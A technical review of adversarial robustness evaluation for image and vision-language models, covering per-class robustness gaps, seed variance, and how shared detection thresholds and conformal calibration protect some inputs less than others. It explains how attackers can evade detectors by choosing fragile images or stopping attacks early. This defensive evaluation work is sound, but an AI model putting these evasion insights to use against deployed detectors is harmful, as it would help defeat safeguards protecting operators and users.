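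The GREAT Score can't be a guaranteed lower bound on the L2 change needed to cause an error in the network itself, although they describe it as one. Dividing all of a model's logits by the same constant leaves every answer and every image's critical ε unchanged, but it changes the probabilities and therefore the scores. It is safer to treat the score as a measure of confidence that roughly tracks robustness. Its ranking of the 17 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the RobustBench ranking, or 0.87 after Shah and colleagues tuned that constant. The finding about cats is more secure than the score because it agrees with what Zhi and colleagues found with real attacks.

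Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models treat classes more unequally, though this depends on how you measure inequality. The gap between the strongest and weakest class grows with the average score, but a model whose scores are all close to zero can't have a large gap. One weak model, with an average of 0.105, had class scores from 0.047 to 0.158, so its strongest class scored more than three times as high as its weakest. In the model with the highest average, 0.526, that ratio was about two. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the mean, was 0.194 for the weak model and 0.105 for the strong one.

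Shah and colleagues also tested five ImageNet models, and in two of them at least one class scored 0.000. A class gets that score only if the model misclassifies almost all of its images before any attack, or gets them right by a tiny margin. A model with a respectable average can therefore fail almost completely on one of its thousand classes, though mostly because its ordinary accuracy on that class is poor.

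Classes can also differ in robustness when their ordinary accuracy is nearly equal. Bosman and colleagues verified the critical ε of 100 test images of each digit on three MNIST networks. One of the networks had an accuracy between 96.8% and 99.0% on every digit, yet its critical ε differed significantly between many pairs of digits. Nine of the ten pairs among the digits 2 to 6 showed no significant difference, so the contrast is mostly between these digits and others such as 0 and 1. The order of the digits also changed from one network to another, and a network could be more robust than another on some digits but less robust on others. A buyer who cares about one class therefore can't assume that the model with the best average is also the best for that class.

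Developers can narrow these gaps during training. Zhi and colleagues gave more weight to the hardest classes, and calculated the weights from the worst plausible mix of classes. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, took models that others had already trained and trained them for two more passes over the data, with an added penalty on the pattern of confusions between classes. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, both averaged over all classes and for the weakest class. The ResNet-18 figures come from Zhi and colleagues, who compared their method with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. The others come from Jin and colleagues, at the setting that gave the best result for the weakest class.

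| Model and data | Average before | Average after | Weakest class before | Weakest class after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 46.6% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 52.5% | 53.5% | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10 with stronger training, CIFAR-10 | 56.2% | 54.5% | 25.8% | 37.6% |
| WideResNet-70-16 with a million generated images, CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 62.7% | 35.1% | 39.3% |
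| WideResNet-28-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 31.3% | 31.1% | 0% | 4% |

Raising the weakest class's robust accuracy usually lowers the average by zero to three points. For ResNet-18, the average over the other nine classes fell from 52.3% to 48.2%. Other methods can lower the average much more. When Jin and colleagues applied an older reweighting method to the more strongly trained WideResNet-34-10, the average dropped by almost ten points and the weakest class gained two. They think reweighting goes wrong because the weakest class on the training images isn't always the weakest on the test images.

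On datasets with many classes, gains in the weakest class can amount to only one or two images. Tiny-ImageNet has 50 test images in each of its 200 classes, so a rise from 0% to 4% in the weakest class means two more images classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, the method of Zhi and colleagues raised the weakest class from 1% to 2% under AutoAttack, a gain of one image. With either method, the weakest CIFAR-10 class is still 14 to 23 points below the average.

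### Training seeds

A robust accuracy figure also describes only one trained copy of a model. Training starts from random weights and shows the images in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, then ran a leading verifier on the same 100 test images for each copy, with a limit of five minutes per image. The share of images that the verifier could certify varied far more across the ten copies than accuracy without an attack, which had a standard deviation of 0.057 points.

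| Budget | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The set-up partly explains the contrast between 0.057 and 28.9. Le and Cao stopped training each copy as soon as it reached 99.4% accuracy, so the copies inevitably had nearly the same accuracy. They also chose budgets at which the certified share falls from high to low. In that range, the mean falls by about 30 points for each extra 0.001 of budget, so a seed that shifted every image's certifiable distance by 0.001, a quarter of one pixel step, would change the score by about that much. The copies may therefore differ much less in the distances they withstand than in the percentage certified at one budget. Some of the variation may also come from the verifier, because images on which it times out count as uncertified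 even if no attack exists.

The spread between training runs still makes it hard to compare training methods. Le and Cao list 11 papers on certified robustness whose largest reported gains were between 2 and 10 points, none with confidence intervals. Those papers mostly used other data and larger networks, so a spread measured on MNIST doesn't carry over directly. But on a second task, recognizing frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was still between 4.9 and 11.8 points. A three-point gain based on one training run of each method could easily be luck, even before counting the few points of chance variation from the choice of test images.

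A developer might respond by training ten copies and keeping the best. Le and Cao tested this by splitting their 100 images in half. On MNIST, copies that did well on one half did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97. On the Mars pictures, the correlation was as low as 0.31. A low correlation is expected there, because with only 50 images in each half, chance can shift a score by about 7 points, as large as most of the differences between the Mars copies. A larger test set might well identify a copy that is really better.

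### Random inputs and chosen inputs

Averages are useful when an attacker perturbs inputs without selecting them and the inputs resemble the test set. Robust accuracy at the attacker's budget is then the share of inputs that the model will get right. An operator who expects 1,000 such attacks on the CIFAR-10 leader at 8/255 should plan for about 247 wrong answers, and accuracy at other budgets doesn't affect that estimate. Averages also give a developer choosing between 50 training settings one number for each, and testing at a single budget saves computation because an attack can stop as soon as it succeeds. Even *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which recommends plotting accuracy against perturbation size, names the mean or median distance to an adversarial example as the most useful single number.

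The estimate fails when the attacker can pick the input. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter can usually choose among many suitable pictures, so the smallest critical ε among them determines whether the attack can succeed. In the example at the start of this section, an attacker with a budget of 2/255 who knows which images are weak always beats model A, even though its robust accuracy at that budget is 70%, and never beats model B.

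An attacker who doesn't know which images are weak can keep trying different ones. If each image withstands attack with probability a, independently of the others, all k images withstand it with probability aᵏ. For the leading CIFAR-10 model, a is its robust accuracy, 0.753. The chance of at least one error is then 57% after three images, 76% after five and 94% after ten, and the attacker needs about four images on average. At a robust accuracy of 87%, the attacker would need about eight. A higher average therefore slows down such an attacker, and it helps most where the operator limits the number of attempts.

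Attackers who know a model's weak spots can find successful attacks faster. Zhi and colleagues warn that attackers can find the vulnerable classes and concentrate on them. Their standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 misclassified about half of all attacked images, but 78% of those from its weakest class. An attacker with a copy of the model can do even better by running the compute-heavy attack only on the candidate images with the smallest logit margins, which tend to be the most vulnerable on most adversarially trained models.

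Some attackers can't choose their input. A person who wants to fool a face-recognition gate has one face, and someone who tampers with a stop sign has to use the sign at that junction. The average doesn't predict whether they will succeed either, because that depends on the critical ε of that one face or sign. When attackers can choose, even the weakest image in a test set makes the model look too robust, because someone who can search a million images will probably find weaker ones than any of the evaluator's 10,000.

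## Why does one detection threshold protect some inputs better than others?

An attacker who can choose among many images will look for one on which the classifier and any attack detector are both weak. Most detectors compare every image's score with the same threshold. This protects images unequally if their scores differ before any attack, or if attacks change some images' scores more than others.

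### What the clean images determine

Developers can set a detection threshold from clean images by choosing the score that only a target share of them exceeds. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* uses 100 clean images and a 2% target, and states that this procedure ensures the detector wrongly flags at most the target share of clean images.

If two of 100 clean images score above the threshold, the false positive rate on those images is 2%, but the threshold would change with a different 100. On new images from the same source, the rate will be between about 0.8% and 6% nine times out of ten, whatever the distribution of the scores. Setting the threshold at the same 2% on 10,000 clean images would narrow that range to between about 1.8% and 2.2%.

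The target applies to the pool as a whole, not to each kind of image in it, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. Suppose a fifth of the pool are night photographs and the rest were taken in daylight. The detector could flag 10% of the night photographs and none of the others, and the developer would still see 2% flagged overall.

The target is also unreliable when the images come from a different dataset than the one used to set up the detector. The sparse-autoencoder study tested several detectors under this kind of change, such as from natural photographs to medical images. One comparison detector measured whether an image's internal features looked more like those of clean or attacked images. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were really attacked, fell from nearly 100% to about 70% on average. The test sets had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so if this detector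 still caught almost every attack, it must have flagged about 43% of the clean images.

The sparse-autoencoder detector did much better, with precision above 90% in most cases when it combined signals from three layers of the model. But a detector that catches every attack with 90% precision still flags 11% of clean images in such a test, more than five times the target.

### Two kinds of image, one threshold

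Suppose half of an operator's images are smooth, such as clear skies, and half are grainy. Before any attack, the detector's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 for the smooth images and mean 2 for the grainy ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets a single threshold of about 3.28, which gives a false positive rate of 5% overall. An attack then adds 3 to the score of any image.

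| | Smooth pictures | Grainy pictures | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean clean score | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 10% | 5% |
| Mean score under attack | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 39% | 96% | 67% |

The operator sees a 5% false alarm rate and a 67% detection rate, but neither figure is close to the true rate for smooth pictures or for grainy ones. Out of 10,000 clean pictures, the detector flags about 500, and all but two or three of them are grainy. Smooth pictures account for 93% of the missed attacks. An attacker who uses only smooth pictures gets past the detector 61% of the time, compared with 33% for one who picks at random.

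Lowering the threshold to 1.72 would catch 90% of attacks on smooth pictures, but it would also flag 61% of clean grainy pictures. Separate thresholds for smooth and grainy pictures would help if the operator could tell the two kinds apart.

In this example the attack changes every score by the same amount, and no picture is easier to attack than another, so the unequal protection comes entirely from differences in the pictures' clean scores.

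Researchers often report the AUROC instead of choosing a threshold. This is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. In the example, the AUROC is 98% for smooth pictures alone, 98% for grainy pictures alone and 93% for both together. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC on every kind of image and still perform poorly with a shared threshold.

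### Small changes leave small traces

Suppose that all clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an attack adds 0.5 to the score for each 1/255 by which it may change a pixel. A threshold of 1.645 then gives a 5% false positive rate on every kind of image. If one image has a critical ε just under 2/255 and another just under 8/255, the smallest successful attack adds about 1 to the first image's score and about 4 to the second's. The detector catches the first attack 26% of the time and the second 99% of the time.

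This gap depends on the attacker stopping early. If the attacker changes both images by 8/255, the detector catches both attacks equally often. But an attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to stop early, and can do so on a fragile image because a smaller change is enough to fool the model.

The best evidence that weaker attacks are harder to detect comes from a defence for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the written description that fits it best. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, add weak and then strong random noise to each incoming image and measure how far CLIP's internal features move each time. If the distances are d_low and d_high, the image's relative drift is

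r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

The features of attacked images often move very little under weak noise but a lot under strong noise, so r is high. For example, r is 0.4 if the features move by 0.20 under weak noise and 0.28 under strong noise, and 1.0 if they move by 0.15 and 0.30. Malik and colleagues add to r a measure of how much CLIP's predicted probabilities change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred and recoloured. If the total reaches 0.7, the defence corrects the features before CLIP chooses a description. A false alarm therefore leads to an unnecessary correction, not a rejected image.

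They then varied the threshold and measured accuracy, averaged over 12 datasets. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 increased accuracy on clean images from 63.3% to 66.3%, because the defence corrected fewer of them needlessly. But accuracy under attacks of 1/255 fell from 60.6% to 53.3%. Under attacks of 4/255 or more, the threshold hardly affected accuracy. At 4/255, accuracy was 61.3% with a threshold of 0.6 and 60.6% with 0.9.

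At the chosen threshold of 0.7, the defence missed about one attack in 15 at 1/255 and one in 400 at 4/255, while wrongly flagging 4.6% of clean images. The weaker attack therefore reduced accuracy more, to 58.5% compared with 61.0% at 4/255, although stronger attacks usually reduce it more.

The weaker attack also reduced accuracy by different amounts on different datasets. The table gives accuracy with the defence, at the same threshold, under a 100-step PGD attack.

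| Dataset | No attack | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 74.3% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.1% | 46.6% | 55.6% |
| DTD (textures) | 39.6% | 32.8% | 38.3% |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 64.9% | 58.9% | 64.1% |
| STL-10 (objects) | 96.3% | 93.5% | 95.8% |
| OxfordPets (cats and dogs) | 85.4% | 83.8% | 85.4% |

At 4/255, every dataset in the table stayed within 1.5 points of its accuracy without an attack. At 1/255, CIFAR-10 lost about ten points and OxfordPets lost less than two. Malik and colleagues attribute the weaker results at 1/255 to attacks that stay below the detection threshold, but accuracy also depends on how well the correction works, so these differences don't directly measure detection.

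The experiment varied the size of the attack but not the fragility of the images. Undefended CLIP classified 66.5% of clean images correctly but 3.4% under attacks of size 1/255, so about 95% of the images it got right were fragile enough to fail at that size. There were too few sturdy images to show whether fragile ones escape detection more often. The attackers also didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could look for a change that fools CLIP while keeping the score below 0.7.

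Malik and colleagues found that r varied even between images attacked with the same budget, and that this spread grew with the budget on every dataset. They also found that r was somewhat higher after 100 attack steps than after 10.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, June 2026) describes a detector that had similar trouble with attacks that search for small changes. The detector uses CLIP to measure how well an image fits ten phrases, such as "An image with noise", and combines the results into one score, with weights based on 200 clean images. The table gives its AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, for attacks on four classifiers.

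| Classifier | Single-step | PGD | AutoAttack | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| ResNet34 | 94.7% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 93.8% | 95.4% | 97.9% | 62.8% | 63.5% |

Krakover and colleagues don't report results at a threshold, but we can estimate them by assuming that clean and attacked scores follow bell curves of the same width. At a 5% false positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 99.6% would then catch about 98% of attacks. It would catch about 29% with an AUROC of 78%, and about 12% with an AUROC of 63%.

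The single-step attack, PGD and AutoAttack all had a budget of 8/255, while CW and DeepFool look for the smallest L2 change that works. The size of the changes could therefore explain the gap, especially as Krakover and colleagues found that larger attacks move CLIP's features further. They offer another explanation, that CW and DeepFool mostly change pixels along the edges of objects, where the changes look less like noise. Their measurements support this, since the perturbations from these two attacks matched the edges in the images more closely than those from the others. But they didn't compare attacks of equal size, so both explanations could be right.

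### Flagging images that are close to a boundary

An older detector works best against the smallest changes. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed running a verifier on every incoming image to find its robustness radius, which is the critical ε computed even for images the model gets wrong. The detector rejects an image if its radius is below a cut-off.

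A small radius, or distance to the decision boundary, can reveal a minimum-norm attack because the attack stops just past that boundary. On a small MNIST network, the average radius was 0.023 for correctly classified clean images, 0.009 after a single-step attack with a budget of 0.1, and 0.002 after the CW attack. Each average comes from only ten images and a fast verifier that underestimates the radius.

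On a larger MNIST network, Liu and colleagues tested a cut-off of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, on 100 images of each kind.

| Type of image | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Clean, correctly classified | 3% |
| Clean, misclassified | 75% |
| Single-step attack, budget 0.1 | 95% |
| Single-step attack, budget 0.05 | 100% |
| CW attack | 100% |
| HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only the model's answers | 100% |

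The check also removes many ordinary mistakes. This network was 98.6% accurate, so it would misclassify about 140 out of 10,000 clean images. At the rates in the table, the check would reject about 100 of these along with about 300 correctly classified images. The error rate would fall from 1.4% on all the images to about 0.4% on those that remain.

On CIFAR-10, the radius still separated correctly classified images from CW and HopSkipJump attacks, but it barely separated those images from single-step attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy of 74%. Another possible reason is that a single large step can move an image well past the boundary, where its radius is no longer small.

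On any network, rejecting every image with a radius of ε or less catches every successful attack of size ε or less, as the score rule did for the linear classifier. The original image is within ε of the attacked one and has a different predicted class, so the attacked image's radius can't be larger than ε. The rule also rejects fragile clean images, those whose own radius is ε or less.

But this rule also rejects every clean image whose critical ε is below the budget. Among correctly classified images, its false positive rate therefore equals the success rate of a perfect attack. For the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench, a perfect radius check at 8/255 would reject about 20% or more of the clean images the model classifies correctly. For an ordinary network, it would reject nearly all of them.

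Liu and colleagues rejected only 3% because their cut-off was a fifth or a tenth of the budgets in their single-step attacks. The guarantee therefore covers only changes of up to 0.01. An attacker who makes larger changes can get past the check by moving the input further from the boundary, as with a logit-margin cut-off.

The false alarms also fall on the same images every time, because an image's radius doesn't change. A person whose photograph is close to a face-recognition boundary would fail the check every time they used that photograph. A radius check protects the most fragile images by refusing to classify them, whether or not anyone has attacked them.

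### Fixed thresholds that held up

In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (January 2026), Nie, Zhang and colleagues used one threshold for CLIP on 16 very different datasets, including cars, food, satellite pictures and slides of human tissue. Their detector blurs each image to remove fine detail and compares CLIP's features before and after. If their similarity is below 0.85, where 1 means the features point in the same direction, the detector treats the image as attacked and tries to repair it. The features of clean images usually change little because CLIP can still recognise the overall shapes, whereas most attacks rely on fine detail that the blur removes.

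The threshold lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.7 points on average, with the largest drops on the food dataset (2.9 points) and the cars dataset (2.5). Accuracy also changed little when Nie and colleagues moved the threshold from 0.78 to 0.86, varying by 1.2 points without an attack and by 1.1 points under attacks of 2/255. They conclude that the threshold does not need tuning for each kind of image.

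They also report that, under attacks of only 1/255, AUROC was above 95% on each of the 15 datasets they tested and mostly between 98% and 99%. This is strong evidence that the score separates weakly attacked images from clean ones, but weaker evidence for the shared threshold, because the smooth and grainy pictures above also had an AUROC of 98% each.

The accuracy figures test the shared threshold more directly, but a false alarm lowers accuracy only if the repair spoils a correct answer, so the false positive rate could be higher than the loss in accuracy. The running times suggest that it was still low. Clean images took 4.16 milliseconds on average with the defence and 3.37 without it, while attacked images took 26.18. If every flagged image took as long as the attacked ones, the defence flagged at most about 3.5% of the clean images in the timing test. The rate could still have been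 higher on some datasets.

Accuracy varied more between datasets under attack. At 1/255, it was 80.7% on food pictures, only 1.2 points lower than without an attack, but on pictures of cats and dogs it fell 23 points, from 88.9% to 65.9%. The detector might have missed more attacks on the pet pictures, or the repair might have failed more often. Averaged over the four datasets (pets, flowers, food and cars), accuracy was 65.3% under a 10-step attack at 1/255 and 75.4% under a 50-step attack at 4/255, so here too the defence did better against the stronger attack.

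With this approach, accuracy fell to 3.7% when Nie and colleagues tried an attack that shifts the colours of the whole picture. Blurring doesn't remove a colour shift, so the features of the blurred copy are misleading too. No threshold on the difference between the two copies is therefore likely to catch the attack reliably. Nie and colleagues reported results by dataset and type of attack, but not by class or image.

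*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, November 2026) describes a detector that kept false alarms low in every group its developers tested. It protects models that turn camera pictures and written instructions into robot movements. An attacker can make the robot fail by placing a small printed patch in the scene. The detector uses the robot's joint sensors to work out where the arm should appear in the picture, then measures how far that is from where the model's visual features place it. A larger distance gives a higher score.

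Wang and colleagues added patches of random noise to clean training images and set the threshold to keep the false positive rate on these images below 5%. They then tested two models, OpenVLA and π0, on four suites of simulated tasks, with 280 clean frames per suite.

| Task suite | False positives, OpenVLA | Detection, OpenVLA | False positives, π0 | Detection, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.8% | 99.8% | 0% | 95.8% |
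| Goal | 1.5% | 99.5% | 0.7% | 91.7% |
| Object | 0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| Long | 2.3% | 91.8% | 3.0% | 91.6% |

No suite had a false positive rate above 3.0%. One reason may be that the detector checks each frame against the arm's true position. A cluttered scene doesn't raise the score unless it makes the model misplace the arm, so clean scores can stay close together across very different scenes. Detectors that looked only at the picture were much less consistent. One, which searches for unusually sharp local changes in brightness, had an average AUROC of 70% on OpenVLA against one attack, but only 29% on its worst suite, where clean frames usually scored higher than attacked ones.

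Wang and colleagues don't make clear whether the four suites share one threshold or each have their own. If each has its own, the results provide little evidence about a shared threshold. They also tested the detector under new lighting and backgrounds without refitting it, and its AUROC was at least 90% in every suite, but they don't report false positives at the old threshold under those conditions.

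Even this detector can score one group of clean frames higher than the rest. If someone bumps the camera, the arm no longer appears where the sensors predict. In a test with the view turned by 5°, the score distinguished the moved camera's frames from normal ones with an AUROC of about 95%. An operator would probably want to know that the camera had moved, but a threshold set beforehand would flag many of these frames as attacks.

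Some attacks were harder to detect than others, depending on where the patch was. For one attack on OpenVLA in the Long suite, the AUROC was 97% when the patch was far from the arm and 92% when it was right beside it, because the nearby patch made the model misplace the arm by a shorter distance. In the other three suites, the patch's distance from the arm made almost no difference on that model.

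The results aren't broken down by scene. The test frames in each suite came from 40 recorded episodes, with seven frames from each. The detector missed 8.2% of attacked frames for OpenVLA in the Long suite, and all of those misses could have come from as few as four episodes.

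## Can a threshold be fitted to the input?

Separate thresholds work well for the smooth and grainy pictures. A threshold of 1.645 gives a 5% false positive rate on smooth pictures, and 3.645 gives the same rate on grainy ones. An attack still adds 3 to every score, so the detector now catches 91% of attacks on both kinds. Under the shared threshold of 3.28, it caught 39% on smooth pictures and 96% on grainy ones. The overall false positive rate is still 5%, but smooth pictures now produce half of the false alarms instead of almost none.

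Separate thresholds correct only for differences between clean scores. They don't help when the smallest successful attack raises a fragile image's score by 1 and a sturdy image's score by 4. Both kinds of image have the same clean scores, so any method based on clean images gives both a threshold of 1.645. To catch 90% of those attacks on fragile images, the operator would have to lower the threshold for fragile images to −0.28, which would also flag 61% of clean fragile images.

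Where clean scores do differ, the operator needs a way to tell the groups apart and enough clean examples of each.

### One threshold per predicted class

Images are easiest to group by the class the classifier predicts. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, used this grouping to catch attacks that change an image more than they need to. Many attacks continue after the model is already 100% confident in the wrong class. The probability can't rise any further, but the logit can, and it often ends up far above that of any genuine image.

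One method sets a limit on the top logit for each class, at Q3 + k × IQR. Q3 is the value that three quarters of the top logits for the class's genuine images fall below, and IQR is the width of the range containing the middle half of those logits. If the middle half of genuine "cat" logits runs from 10 to 14, then k = 3 puts the limit for cats at 14 + 3 × 4 = 26. With k = 3, the limits wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images on any of the five models tested.

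An attacker who stops at an ordinary logit gets past this check, as the researchers acknowledge. They proposed it only as a first defence that takes little compute. A cut-off on the logit margin complements it by catching attackers who stop just past the boundary, but an attacker can still aim for the wide range in between, where most genuine images lie.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) applies the same grouping to a different score. A second network, the verifier, processes each image, and the score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's answer. If the classifier answers "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 30%, the score is 0.7. The threshold for "dog" is the score that 95% of clean images classified as dogs stay below. A class with fewer than 20 such images gets a threshold computed from all classes together.

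The false positive rate on clean images averaged between 5.1% and 5.6% on three datasets, close to the 5% target. The rate for a single class is much less certain. STL-10 has 5,000 labelled training images, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far used 15% of them, about 75 per class, to set the thresholds. With 75 images, the true rate for a class will be between about 2% and 11% nine times out of ten. With the minimum of 20 images, it could easily be above 20%.

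Per-class thresholds can still be much better than a shared one. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) describes a program that looks for unfamiliar abnormalities in tissue slides, with no attacker involved. A shared threshold that accepted 99% of all scores rejected almost no healthy tissue, but it rejected a significant fraction of the abnormalities the program was trained to recognize. These abnormalities scored differently from healthy tissue and from one another, so the developers set a separate threshold for each predicted class.

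### Scores that adjust to the image

Adjusting the score can have the same effect as adjusting the threshold. If the detector subtracted 2 from the score of every grainy picture, a threshold of 1.645 would suit both kinds. Some detectors try to adjust the score without sorting images into groups, by comparing each image with a changed copy of itself.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, compare how far CLIP's features move under weak and strong random noise, as Malik and colleagues do, with noise of up to 4/255 and up to 32/255. If the distances are d₄ and d₃₂, the score is

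τ = (d₃₂ − d₄) / (length of the original features)

Suppose the features have length 10. If they move by 2 under the weak noise and 4 under the strong noise, τ is 0.2. If they move by 1 and 6, which is more typical of an attacked image, τ is 0.5. The cut-off is 0.32 for every image in all 16 datasets, so only τ depends on the image.

Above the cut-off, the defence adds a correction designed to push the features away from where the attack left them. Below the cut-off, it usually multiplies the correction by e^(10(τ − 0.32)). An image with a τ of 0.30 still gets 82% of the correction, and one with a τ of 0.12 gets 14%. A small misjudgement near the cut-off therefore matters less than under an all-or-nothing rule.

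Under AutoAttack at 1/255, CLIP's average accuracy was 0.07% without the defence and 56.9% with it. The defence lowered average accuracy on clean images by less than one point, to 60.5%. The second noise level seems to matter a great deal, because accuracy under AutoAttack was only 10.4% when Deng and colleagues replaced τ with an older score that uses weak noise alone.

The protection was still uneven. On food pictures, accuracy was 80.2% under attack and 80.9% on clean images, but on satellite pictures it was 27.8% under attack and 39.3% on clean images. On a set of tissue slides with two possible answers, accuracy under attack was 50.6%, no better than guessing. These figures combine detection with correction, so they don't show which of the two failed. The attackers didn't know about the defence. Processing one image took 44 milliseconds, compared with 26 and 35 for two rival methods.

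### Reading many cut-offs at once

Many detectors have another cut-off for what counts as suspicious within an image. For example, a detector may search for a printed patch by looking for areas where the network's internal signals are unusually strong, and someone has to choose how strong a signal must be to count as unusual.

In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) examined the choice of threshold on 3,334 ImageNet pictures with zero, one, two or four patches. They counted the cells in an early layer whose signal was at least a fraction β of the strongest signal. Counts for clean and attacked pictures differed at some values of β and overlapped at others. The best β depends on the dataset, the model and the attack, and an attacker who knows the chosen β can make a patch that looks normal at that value.

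SpaNN therefore uses 20 values of β, from 0 to 0.95. At each value it keeps the cells above the cut-off, groups neighbouring cells into clusters and records four numbers: the number of cells kept, the number of clusters, how spread out the clusters are, and how much that spread varies. A small neural network turns these 80 numbers into one score, and it can learn how the pattern changes as β rises instead of relying on a single value.

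The table gives the share of correct decisions on clean pictures and on pictures where the attack had fooled the classifier. Themis uses fixed internal cut-offs. Jedi measures how disordered each area of the picture is, and its cut-off depends partly on the picture.

| ImageNet attack | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% |
| Two patches | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% |
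| Four patches | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% |

With one patch, the fixed cut-offs did slightly better. Themis was designed for pictures with at most one patch, so its collapse on pictures with two may have little to do with its cut-offs. Jedi's results suggest that fitting a cut-off to the picture isn't enough by itself.

SpaNN's running time grows almost in proportion to the number of cut-offs, and accuracy improves little beyond ten cut-offs. The final score still needs a threshold, and the method doesn't ensure that one threshold works for every kind of image.

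### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate, for any detector and any distribution of scores. Suppose an operator has scores for 99 clean images, and a new clean image arrives from the same source. The new image's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores. If the detector flags the image only when its score ranks in the top five, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

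*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) defines an image's p-value as one plus the number of clean images that look at least as suspicious, divided by one plus the total number of clean images. If there are 99 clean images and four look at least as suspicious, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(1 + 99) = 0.05, and the detector flags the image.

The guarantee doesn't cover how many attacks a detector catches. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy it and catch 5% of attacks. The 5% false positive rate is an average over the sets of clean images that the operator might have collected. With one set of 99, the true rate will be between about 2% and 9% nine times out of ten. Bates and colleagues warn that the error rate can be too high for many users with "unlucky" data. They offer a stricter guarantee that holds for a chosen share of users,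 such as 95%, but a detector that meets it can catch fewer outliers.

The average also covers all kinds of image, as in the earlier example with night photographs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they were right more often for everyone else.

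Operators can fix this for groups they define in advance by doing the same calculation separately within each group, which gives each group its own guarantee. For smooth and grainy pictures, the resulting thresholds are close to 1.645 and 3.645.

### Why the guarantee can't cover every single input

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each image rather than for each group. Barber and colleagues restate a result from Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If a method must be right at least 95% of the time for every possible patient, its predicted ranges have to be infinitely wide on average for almost every patient.

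The data almost never include another patient exactly like the new one, so without an assumption that similar patients respond similarly, the new patient's response could be anything.

By the same reasoning, a detector guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of flagging each clean picture, whatever the source, would catch only about 5% of attacks. The operator's source might occasionally produce any given picture, however strange, without an attack, but so rarely that a few hundred clean images would almost certainly not include it. The detector can therefore flag that picture no more than about 5% of the time, and the same limit applies to every picture, including attacked ones.

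Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which limits the error rate to α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One way to meet it is to set the overall error rate to α × δ instead of α. For a 5% limit in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, this method sets the overall rate to 0.5%. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.5% / 10% = 5%. Their main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the data.

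On the smooth and grainy pictures, an overall false alarm rate of 0.5% requires a shared threshold of about 4.33. The detector would then catch 75% of attacks on grainy pictures and 9% of those on smooth ones. This limits false alarms in every large group, but makes the detector nearly useless on the smooth half of the pictures.

A useful guarantee is possible if the groups are simple enough for the amount of data. A fixed list of groups is simple, but the set of all neighbourhoods of similar images is not, at least when similarity means distance in pixels. For images with 3,072 numbers, one theorem about a slightly stronger form of the guarantee rules out a useful result with about 1,500 examples or fewer. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) notes that many recent methods aim for more than the average guarantee but face the same limits.

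### How many clean examples each group needs

An operator who wants to be confident in a particular threshold, not just in the average one, needs a minimum number of clean examples. The highest threshold the data can support is the highest score among the n clean images. It is too low if more than 5% of all clean images would score above it.

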